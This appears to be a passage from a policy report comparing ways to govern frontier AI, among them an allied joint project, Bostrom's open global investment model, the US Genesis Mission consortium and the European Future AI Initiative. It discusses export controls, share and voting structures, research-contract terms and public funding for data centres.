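Allied governments had no formal part in any of this. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, calls their loss of access "mere collateral damage" of American domestic policy and concludes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI. Dean Ball complained on X that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China had shut Britain out of America's best models. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the decision to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. These are commentators' reactions and do not measure harm. Users in allied countries could still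 turn to other models, which they could not do if one project had the only frontier system.

Anthropic had no treaty with Britain or Japan, so the episode doesn't prove that the United States would treat treaty partners the same way. But a similar order to an allied project would stop its foreign scientists, and perhaps its foreign governors, from using the model they had helped pay for. Moving copies abroad might not solve the problem. The letter that ended the controls, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer", so the United States had claimed authority over copies already in other countries.

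Before funding the project, the founders could ask Congress to exempt it from export controls. A later Congress could repeal the exemption, but a president would find it harder to cut off the allies suddenly.

Forethought's kill switches are a cruder protection that would let the allies shut the project down for everyone if the United States took it over. That threat is believable if the allies fear permanent domination, but much less so over an 18-day suspension, since Canada would hardly wreck a trillion-dollar project because of a disputed security flaw. The power to withhold keys for a few weeks would be more useful, because the allies could respond in proportion.

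The allies might also threaten to leave and build their own system. Leicht sketches such a coalition, made up of the European Union, Canada and Australia, though he doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join. Japan and South Korea are important to the chip industry but depend on American military protection. That dependence also weakens Forethought's suggestion that allies could get good terms by threatening to withhold chips and equipment.

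### What the allies should settle before joining

An allied project would be more likely to reach the frontier than the other proposed public laboratories, because it would start with the leading companies and most of the chips. But those companies would have to stop competing and work on contract. Supporters of open global investment think spreading ownership of the existing companies would be more practical, especially if AGI is close. Intelsat's members took two years to agree on interim terms after Congress acted, and AI could change a lot in that time.

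The allies' power over decisions would come mostly from jointly approving the major ones and holding a share of the keys. The partners in Belfield's plan would have neither power. Citizens would have a say only through their governments, and people outside the founding countries would have almost no say. Forethought's terms of use are clearer, with a fixed division of profits and graded access to models. The treaty doesn't rule out military use, though, and the American majority could decide many questions about who gets which service.

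The timing of the permanent agreement could decide whether the arrangement lasts. Forethought proposes that the founders negotiate it within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that comes first. Intelsat's members could wait because the allies' bargaining position was improving. If AGI widened the American lead, the allies would be negotiating when their position was weakest, so they should get the later cut in the American vote written into the first treaty.

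## Open global investment: spreading ownership of AI companies instead

Governments that want a say over advanced AI could build a laboratory together or buy shares in existing companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, calls the second approach open global investment. Companies would keep developing AGI, by which he means AI capable enough to transform the economy, jobs and national security. He thinks the world already roughly follows this model and could move closer to it. He is not strongly committed to the model, but wants people to be able to compare it with more radical plans. He intends it for the years before full superintelligence, after which governance may need much deeper changes.

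### The five elements

The open global investment model combines wide international ownership, protection against expropriation, stronger corporate governance, government rules for AI, and any international agreements that prove possible.

Anyone could buy shares, including people and governments in rival countries, with any one country limited to perhaps 20% of a company. Shareholders would get profits and votes, and a rival government that owned part of the leading company might race a little less hard. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a rough estimate of the effect. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the risk of disaster in the model is 80%. If the rival owned 20% of the leader and cared only about profit, losing would be worth a fifth as much to it as winning, and the risk would fall only to 75%. Bostrom doesn't expect shareholding to make America's rivals give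 up their own projects.

Some shares could carry more votes than others, which could reward countries for accepting safety rules. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with ten votes each. Founders might hold shares with 1,000 votes each. A company with 900 one-vote shares, 99 ten-vote shares and a single founder's share would have 2,890 votes in total. A country outside the framework that bought ten shares would own 1% of the company and have 0.35% of the votes. A country inside it could have 3.5% of the votes for the same stake.

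A government can expropriate a company by seizing it, and a special tax that takes nearly all its profits has much the same effect. Governments would be tempted to do this to AI companies that made enormous profits while replacing workers. Bostrom borrows some defences from oil and mining firms in unstable countries, such as putting valuable assets abroad and bringing in powerful local investors who would resist a seizure. He also suggests data centres that shut down unless enough countries keep sending them coded messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down.

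To strengthen corporate governance, boards would meet more often and have their own resources to check on managers. A public benefit charter would give directors more freedom to sacrifice profit, and charities with a duty to humanity would ideally own a large block of shares. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic has put shares amounting to about 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth about $70 billion when the company went public, but they carry almost no votes.

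The host government would set safety standards and could stop a company from training or selling a model. Laws take time to write, so officials might also meet the company regularly or place representatives inside it. Bostrom calls this a double veto, because a risky project needs approval from both the company and the government, whereas a project in a state laboratory needs only the government's. The company's veto is weak when there are several companies, since a competitor can build what one of them refuses to.

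International agreements are the vaguest part of the proposal. States could add safety rules or arms control whenever it was politically possible, and the companies would not have to wait for these agreements.

### How it compares with a state project

Bostrom sets his model against a national project like the Manhattan Project, a CERN for AGI and an Intelsat for AGI. He calls his remarks brief and tentative, and they come to roughly this:

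| Model | Who shares in it | Would today's companies accept it? | Practicality and speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | The host country only | Less likely, since the state would take over | Needs huge public funding, but could move fast once running |
| CERN | Potentially the whole world | Less likely | Slow to set up, hard to protect from spies, and perhaps slower than companies |
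| Intelsat | Member states, roughly by contribution | Less likely, since they might get only contract work | Needs a treaty and state funding |
| Open global investment | Anyone with money to invest | More likely, since they keep their businesses | Can start now under existing law |

He compares inclusiveness using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). If Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is still extremely unequal but less so than the national project.

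This is a clever point against nationalisation, but the estimate covers shares in general, and ownership of AI companies may be more concentrated. It also relies on influence being proportional to shareholding, which is often not the case. An international project could exceed both figures, and Bostrom accepts that one modelled on CERN might be fairer. He also concedes that other countries might prefer one modelled on Intelsat because their profits would not be subject to American tax.

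Speed is a better argument for his model. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the regulator on 26 October 2026, and its shares were trading 24 days later. Companies prepare for months before filing, but Intelsat's members took two years to agree even on interim terms.

Much of this practicality depends on leaving several companies in competition, which does nothing to slow the race. Bostrom also describes a version with one company, which could pause for safety without losing its lead. This version would be much harder to introduce, because the government would have to help the company absorb or hold back its competitors and exempt it from antitrust law. It would also bring back many of the dangers of a single allied project. Bostrom doesn't choose between the versions, but a government would have to decide whether it wants a policy it can introduce quickly or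 one that leaves room for caution.

### What a 1% stake buys

When Bostrom wrote in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November with the largest share offering on record, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have yet to receive.

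Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that up to 20% of the shares on offer were for retail investors. The offering was only about 5.4% of the company, so retail investors could together get up to about 1% of the company.

OpenAI has had more trouble. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, so a 1% stake would have cost at least $14 billion. It has since cut those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion and postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. A 1% stake would now cost $12.5 billion, and the whole round would buy 1.6% of the company.

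By 1 December Anthropic was trading at about $1.4 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), so a 1% stake costs about $14 billion. That is more than the EU is offering in public money for large AI data centres. The most likely government buyers are countries with large investment funds, such as the United Arab Emirates. Exame lists the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX among the expected investors in OpenAI's funding round. Even a rich buyer needs US approval for some purchases, because a US government committee can block a foreign stake or limit its voting rights on security grounds.

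The number of votes depends on the class of share. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has about 240 million ordinary shares, which carry 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. One percent of the company is about 180 million shares, so a government that bought that many ordinary shares would have about 1.2% of the votes. This is more than 1% because many other shares, including Amazon's and Google's, normally carry no votes.

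But these votes decide very little. Anthropic's co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can decide how to use it. They can therefore outvote all the public shareholders combined, unless they fail to reach a majority among themselves, in which case the special share follows the public vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, the foundation alone appoints the directors, so a 1% stake would not help choose them either.

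A large shareholder might still get meetings with managers. It could also sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, a power Bostrom lists among those of foreign governments. But $14 billion is a lot to pay for access to managers and the right to sue.

### Fairness to people who own nothing

Share ownership follows existing wealth, so the people who most need a share of AI's benefits are the least able to buy shares. Bostrom agrees that this is unfair but asks what the realistic alternative is, since people in poor countries would probably have even less influence over a purely American project. Governments, charities and religious bodies could invest on their behalf, and taxes on AI profits would pay for public services.

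His answer holds when the alternative is a national project, but not for every alternative. Forethought's treaty would give other countries 10% of the project for free if they obeyed the treaty's limits, whereas a 10% stake in a $1.4 trillion company would cost them $140 billion. Most of the tax revenue would also go to rich countries, above all the host.

Bostrom considers an argument that the distribution of ownership doesn't matter. If superintelligence opened up space, one slightly generous person with 1,000 galaxies could give everyone alive ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of them. He doesn't rely on this argument, partly because such riches may never arrive and partly because people also care about having more than others. Few governments would accept a promise of such gifts in place of shares.

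Some critics think founders and early investors made a catastrophe more likely by starting an AI race and shouldn't receive a fortune for it. At the offering price, each Anthropic founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, though each has pledged to give away 80% of it. Bostrom replied online that there should be a presumption against retroactively taking property from people who followed the rules of the time. He suggested that governments could instead tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example with an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion.

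A tax with that threshold would take nothing from any of Anthropic's founders at today's prices. Bostrom was only illustrating the idea, and a government could set the threshold much lower. But his model rules out rates close to 100%, which he says would amount to confiscation, so someone who thinks the founders deserve almost nothing will not accept his answer.

### Profit, and who controls the company

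Shareholders usually want profit, and a company under pressure to deliver it may release a model too early. Bostrom replied that governments could ban harmful products and offer prizes for useful ones. Shareholders also have to live in the world the company creates, so some will care about more than dividends. When critics said that managers might misuse a company for their own ends, he answered that officials and heads of charities abuse their positions too. He thinks the choice depends mostly on whether one trusts the particular people who would run the companies or those who would run a state project.

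Anthropic is an interesting test because its investors can't outvote its founders. On the day it listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as more cautious. He finds that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but won't slow the wider pace of development unless the rest of the industry does, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. Besides votes, the company faces pressure from its spending commitments. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is about 13 years of revenue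 at its third-quarter rate. Whoever elects the board, the company has to keep growing to pay those bills.

Protecting a company from its shareholders also weakens the case for open investment. Shareholders who control a company can push it toward profit, so Bostrom suggests special share classes that let founders keep control after a listing. These help protect the company's mission, but they leave the public with mostly money from its investment and very little say, so the influence he wanted to spread stays with a few people.

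Control of Anthropic would remain narrow even after the founders left, because the trust's power to choose most directors has no end date. The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have been members of its holding company for 90 days. Mowshowitz finds that until the founders leave, they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

### When the host state overrides its investors

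Critics told Bostrom that no foreign government would trust an American promise under Donald Trump. He replied that foreigners still buy American assets and that the US government's long-term borrowing costs are not unusually high. Investors therefore still seem to trust American property law, even if they trust other American promises less. This is reasonable evidence that a foreign shareholder would be allowed to keep its shares.

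Foreign investors could keep their shares in an AI company and still lose access to its AI. In June, the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models without taking anyone's property. Dividends would do little to help a country that had relied on such a model in its hospitals or armed forces. Bostrom expects that the United States may restrict sales abroad and that rivals may therefore build their own systems. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, also lets the president make companies put government orders first, even if the government owns no shares in them.

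### Money for many, control for few

Open global investment does best on capability, because the companies are already at the frontier and can raise money quickly. Anthropic's offering raised about twice what the International Centre for Future Generations estimated a world-class AI developer would cost over three years. But this funding depends on investors' confidence, which can weaken quickly, as OpenAI's struggle to fill a smaller round shows.

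Open global investment is much weaker on decision rights. Small groups of founders and trustees control the companies, and only the host government can overrule them. Its terms of use are also weak, because shareholders get part of the profits but have to buy the product like any other customer, at whatever price the company sets.

Property law is older and better tested than any AI treaty, so a financial stake in an AI company might well outlast a consortium's charter. But shares would not protect access to the technology. A government spending $14 billion should therefore also ask for protections such as a long-term service contract and a data centre on its own territory. Bostrom notes that the host country could seize the data centre as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

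## The Genesis Mission Consortium: the US programme now running

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme that uses AI to speed up research in science and engineering. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and its consortium brings companies and universities together with the government's national laboratories. Unlike the proposed allied or international laboratory, the consortium already has members, money and written rules. The mission is also much less ambitious than those proposals because it does not aim to build superintelligence, although officials now use that word for it.

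### From the executive order to the consortium

Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of supercomputers, AI tools and scientific data, and to train models on the government's datasets. The department runs 17 national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons.

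Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads the mission. He spent 22 years at IBM and became its head of research, according to El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026). He aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* quotes him putting the country's research spending at $1 trillion a year. It will be hard to tell whether he succeeds, because the easiest things to count, such as papers and patents, are poor measures of how useful the research was.

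The Department of Energy launched the consortium on 9 February 2026 (University of Washington, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium*, 2026). TechWerx, which the research organisation RTI International operates for the department, administers it. The department lists four working groups that members can join, covering AI models, data standards, computing infrastructure, and robotics. Before the launch, the department had signed up 24 technology companies as partners, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*.

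The consortium grew from about 40 member organisations in July to about 70 in late November. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that around 15 federal agencies, including NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Department, have committed more than $5 billion to the wider mission. In June the energy department agreed a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

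### Science projects with a new vocabulary

Gil has complained that people talk about the mission as if AI were its purpose. "It's AI for something — for science, for engineering," he says in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*.

The national laboratories already run detailed simulations of things such as reactors and materials. Gil wants to use the results to train AI models that can predict what a full simulation would show, in much less time than it takes to run one. AI agents would then handle every stage of research, from proposing a hypothesis to designing the experiment and analysing the results. In one project, Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a "digital twin" of its experimental fusion machine, a computer model on which engineers can test settings before using them on the real device.

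The Department of Energy called this kind of work AI in July, but by October it was calling it "Super Intelligence", or SI, in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The new name followed Trump's attempt to rebrand the whole technology. The projects have narrow aims, such as designing enzymes or finding geothermal energy.

The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), the contract template for teams that win funding, gives its purpose as developing and deploying "self-improving AI models". Taken literally, the phrase describes the technology Jacob Coxon warned about when he left Anthropic. But the template doesn't define the term, and the funded work is much more ordinary. A team organises a set of scientific data, then trains a model on it to do a specified job. The department probably means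 models that get better as new experimental results come in, and it should say so.

### Who sets the priorities

Under the executive order, the energy secretary draws up a list of at least 20 scientific challenges. The president's science adviser then works with other agencies to expand it, and the secretary updates it every year to match the administration's priorities. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the department published its first list, with 26 challenges, in February.

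Companies and universities can propose projects and take part in the working groups, but the order gives them no vote on the list. This is almost the reverse of SEMATECH, where each company had a vote and the government official only observed. An elected government can therefore direct the programme toward problems that companies would neglect, or toward whatever the president prefers.

The order tells the secretary to structure partnerships so that they "maximize public benefit", but it doesn't define the phrase. Its last section says that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a taxpayer could not use it to challenge a partnership that mostly benefited one company. OpenAI's public promises, by comparison, lasted best when an outsider could go to court over them. The secretary must report each year on what the partnerships achieve, but the report goes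 to the president.

### Patents, data and models

Joining the consortium doesn't seem to settle who owns what. RTI International says members will work together "under future project agreements", so the important terms will be set later. The template shows what the department wants from teams it funds.

Teams typically keep their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them. The government also has march-in rights. If a university patents a catalyst and licenses it exclusively to a company that doesn't use it, the department could require a licence for a competitor on reasonable terms. It could do the same if the owner was failing to meet a health or safety need. Owners must also manufacture their products substantially in the United States unless they can show that this isn't commercially feasible. If they break this rule, the department can take the patent.

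For data, the template has an open version and a proprietary one:

| | Open version | Proprietary version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New data that a team delivers | The government can use and publish all of it | The team can keep organised datasets and data from model-building confidential for a set number of years |
| Data that a company developed earlier at its own expense | The government can use and publish whatever the team delivers | The government can use it but mostly cannot release it |
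| Transfers to foreign-controlled organisations | Ordinary export law applies | For two years after the project ends, the team needs the department's permission |

The template leaves the number of years blank for the department to fill in. That number could matter a lot, as Celera's short-lived control over some genes showed. But a company with valuable data might refuse to join a project that would publish it at once.

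In either version, a team cannot protect its summary report or general test results, and it must plan to release the data behind a scientific paper when the paper is published. It must also say which software and models it will make open source and justify any exceptions. The department launched a separate Genesis Open Models Initiative in August, according to its page *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

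The partners in each team divide ownership rights to the AI models among themselves in a project agreement. But the template calls for them to make the finished model available to scientists through the American Science Cloud, the mission's shared computing system. A company could own a model that researchers across the country can use.

Under the proprietary version's foreign rule, a team could not sell an unpublished model to a Canadian company without permission during the two years, but it could give the same model to the whole world under a free public licence. The rule makes some sense if the aim is to stop foreign companies from gaining an exclusive advantage from American research, but less sense as a security measure, since China could download the free model too.

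Foreign organisations also need a waiver to join a funded team. Gil told El País that "America first" does not mean America alone, and the agreement with Japan supports his claim. But foreign partners join by invitation, and foreign universities have no general right to take part.

The funded projects are unclassified, and the teams can publish their research. Team members get no access to classified information, though the department can review the results at any time and decide that something needs to be classified. But outsiders will probably see only part of what the government does with the shared platform, because the order requires it to meet national security standards and some of the laboratories connected to it do secret weapons work.

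### Where the public money goes

In March the department offered $293 million to teams that would apply AI to the listed challenges. Gil told Axios that it received more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times as many as for any earlier call. It selected 278 in July, fewer than 6% of them. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) divides them by the organisation in charge:

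| Lead organisation | Awards | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | 168 | 60% |
| National laboratories | 87 | 31% |
| Companies | 19 | 7% |
| Non-profits | 4 | 1% |

Companies led few teams, but they made up 157 of the 342 participating institutions, more than any other group. One reason is that large teams had to include a private partner, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

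In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six small ones, and put the total at 297 projects. Most of the money goes to a small share of them. The largest of the July awards gives $60 million over three years to a project on building and running nuclear plants. That award and the 12 larger October ones total $219 million. If it all came from the $293 million call, the other 284 projects would share $74 million, or about $260,000 each on average. That pays for a small team to try out an idea, and the department reviews projects after six months to decide which should continue.

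The department's totals don't show how much goes to energy, basic science and security. Nine of the 12 October projects give a rough idea. Three concern energy or raw materials (fusion, geothermal energy and rare earths), four are in physics or biology, and two are about specialised chips and quantum computing. None of the nine has a stated military purpose, although chips that survive radiation are useful in weapons as well as in space.

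Genesis may do more for national security than a call for publishable research would show. Secret work would not appear in such a call, and the government has other ways to pay its own laboratories. In December 2025, for example, the department announced $320 million for AI projects that went largely to national laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*.

### What a gift of computing buys

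Eleven companies promised the consortium $2.4 billion in October, in the form of AI tools and credits for computing time. The pledges that Wilkinson reports break down as follows:

| Donor | Pledge | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | $1 billion | 42% |
| AMD | $500 million | 21% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | 8% |
| Eight others, including Anthropic and Google | $700 million | 29% |

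Nvidia and AMD, which both design AI chips, account for 62.5% of the total. By late November industry had promised $2.5 billion.

The list price of such a gift can differ from both its cost to the company and its value to the scientists. Suppose a company offers computing time with a list price of $100 million. If the machines would otherwise stand idle, providing it might cost only $30 million. Scientists given $100 million in cash might have spent $50 million on computing and the rest on staff and instruments. The company would still announce a $100 million gift. If customers were queuing for the same machines, though, the company would be giving up most of that sum in lost sales.

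Cash is also more flexible than credits for one company's chips. SEMATECH moved most of its budget to equipment makers when its plans changed. A consortium can't use chip credits to hire a biologist or to pay for a rival's chips if they turn out to be better.

Donors can expect something in return. A research group that spends three years writing software for one company's chips will find it expensive to switch when the credits run out, so the donation may lead to later sales. Companies also learn how scientists use their products. They can influence the standards for data and for checking whether a model is reliable through the working groups, and a company that supplies models has an interest in how strict those checks are.

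A gift can also earn goodwill from a government that regulates the donor and buys from it. Anthropic's contribution was announced less than two weeks after a court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. No evidence connects the two, and Anthropic had been a partner in the mission for months, but a company in that position has a good reason to help the government.

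Still, the department would be foolish to turn the gifts down. Gil has been open about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers, and Congress has not given him the money to fix it. The donors also include two competing chipmakers and several competing AI companies, which makes it less likely that one of them will capture the programme. The department could reduce the remaining risk by publishing how it values each gift and how long it lasts, and by making sure teams can move their data and software to another supplier.

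The $2.4 billion in pledges is large for science, but it is about a third of 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. It buys scientists a lot of computing time without giving the government a significant share of the industry's capacity.

### Does Genesis take money from other research?

Some reports in 2026 claimed that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed them in an interview about the mission's first year (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

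The overall figures give him some support. Funding for the department's Office of Science reached $8.4 billion in 2026, and its ten laboratories had a record operating budget, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission*. But funding for existing work can fall even when the total grows. If a budget rises from 100 to 102 and a new programme takes 6, only 96 is left for everything else. Only a breakdown by field would show whether that has happened here.

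The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the NSF from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion, a reduction more than 16 times the size of the $293 million Genesis call. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, quotes Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, who welcomed the Genesis money but worried about it coming alongside such a cut. He pointed out that the NSF had paid for decades of the research that led to today's AI, and that future advances might come from biologists or mathematicians as well as from AI researchers.

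Nothing shows that the NSF's money would go to Genesis, so this would not strictly be a diversion. It is also only a request, and in January 2026 Congress largely reversed an earlier round of proposed science cuts. Gil defended the administration's record that month, telling El País that "Trump believes in science". His better argument is that he keeps asking Congress for additional money. But if Congress refuses and he expands Genesis anyway, he will have to find the money elsewhere.

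### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Genesis helps scientists use AI. Two other initiatives from the autumn of 2026 deal with the companies that build it.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee their work, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An outside auditor could still find problems that a company's staff had missed or chosen to ignore, but a company that disliked the findings could leave the accord.

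Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and Trump said it would also protect the interests of all Americans.

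Those two aims can conflict. If a dangerous model needed six more months of testing, the delay might protect Americans but reduce the country's lead. The task force answers to a president who has rejected calls to slow down, so it is fairly clear that keeping the lead would usually take priority. The task force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Trump's announcement promised nothing to people in other countries.

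Genesis could give the government some leverage over the companies, because the government has data and scientific instruments that they want. The executive order already makes outside partners pass security checks, but these protect federal data and computers and don't cover what a partner builds in its own laboratory. The department could offer its best data only to companies that let independent auditors examine their most advanced models. This would turn a voluntary promise into a condition of access. The companies might refuse, however, and the department needs their computers about as much as they need its data.

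### Help for scientists, but no control over the frontier

Genesis can give scientists access to frontier AI, but it doesn't have a frontier laboratory of its own. Its plans depend on the AI supercomputers of the largest technology companies, as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains. The government's own strength is in data and equipment. Teams have prepared hundreds of datasets for AI so far, but Gil says the data still needs a huge amount of work. Most of the funded projects are only months old, so it is too early to judge their science.

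The energy secretary and the White House decide which problems scientists work on. Nobody in the programme decides how capable the companies' next models should be or whether they are safe to release. Gil knows that many people in AI worry about the risks of scaling it up so fast, and he thinks successes in fusion or quantum computing will win them over. Such successes would be a good reason to want AI in science, but they would not show whether a much more capable system was safe.

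The terms of use are better for the public than OpenAI's, because the government can use what it pays for and much of the research must be made public. But they favour American organisations, and the proprietary terms allow useful data to be kept private for years.

The mission's biggest weakness is that it may not last, as Gil seems to recognise. It rests on an executive order, which the next president could cancel in a day. He told Axios that the mission needs more money and a law with support from both parties. Congress has been cautious so far. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. In late November the department was still running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December. The companies have pledged more than five times what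 the committee proposed, although their pledges may cover several years.

A law would make the mission harder to cancel and give Congress a good chance to fix the order's vague promise of public benefit. Congress could define what partnerships owe the public, limit how long teams can keep data private, and require the yearly report to be published. It could also give someone outside the department the right to sue if a partnership broke those rules.

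## The European Future AI Initiative and the programmes behind it

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a plan for a non-profit research laboratory that seven European states would jointly own and companies would help fund. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. Unlike the Genesis Mission, EFAI would have its own laboratory, but the laboratory does not yet legally exist and has no director or staff.

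### From a promised CERN to seven data centres

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool Europe's resources much as CERN does. The International Centre for Future Generations followed the CERN model closely and designed a single institution to build trustworthy general-purpose AI. It estimated that the institution would need at least €10 billion a year.

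The Commission decided to pay for computers first. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, in a partnership it called "akin to a CERN for AI" (European Commission, 2025). Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025) reports that the first plan was for four sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The Research Council was still a plan in May 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *Inside InvestAI* (2025).

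Von der Leyen said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that CERN lets the best minds in the world work together, and that she wanted the gigafactories to do the same. But CERN's members agree on a research programme before they build machines for it, whereas a gigafactory's customers would each bring their own project, such as a drug model or a customer-service chatbot.

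Poland's bid for a medium-sized gigafactory shows how the funding would work. A private consortium would build and run the data centre. Poland and the EU would each buy 17% of its computing capacity, and the operator would sell the other two-thirds commercially, as the deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, explains in Rzeczpospolita's *Standerski*. Poland has promised €100 million for its share, and the EU would match it. The site would start with at least 25,000 chips and grow to 75,000, and it could cost more than 10 billion złoty (about €2.4 billion), according to Forsal.pl's *Polska stawia na AI. Rząd otwiera drogę do udziału w europejskiej Gigafabryce*. The public purchases make the investment less risky, but private customers would have to provide most of the revenue and would decide how most of the chips were used.

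In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. The EU could give up to €500 million to each of four medium-sized projects and up to €1 billion to each of three large ones, a total of up to €5 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Member states match that sum, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, and the Commission hopes for at least another €20 billion from private investors.

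The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* calculates that American technology companies are spending about 20 times that amount on data centres this year. The annual gap is wider, because the European money covers several years. Bidding for the gigafactories closed on 12 November. Contracts will be signed in 2027, and the first sites may take up to 18 months after that to open, so EFAI will have to start without them.

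The other programmes behind EFAI are smaller. In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) as a €107 million pilot. The network helps researchers get computing time, data and training, to use AI in their own fields and to improve AI itself. It is the closest thing so far to the Research Council von der Leyen promised, but by the think tank's cost figure, its pilot budget would fund a frontier laboratory for about four days.

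There were also 19 "AI factories", hubs that give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers, as of April 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. Europe therefore had a good deal of shared computing before EFAI, but no shared laboratory with its own researchers.

### What public institutions have trained so far

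The language model Apertus is a useful measure of what public money has produced in Europe. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 with its weights, training data and code. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for Apertus. Training a model on this scale is a serious scientific achievement for two universities and a computing centre, but it takes less than a hundredth of the 10²⁷ calculations at which Forethought's treaty would require permission.

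The EU's next attempt is bigger. In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it would show that "we can match the best" (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). EUROPA won up to 2.5% of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for a year, according to *Sovereign Compute* (aicentral).

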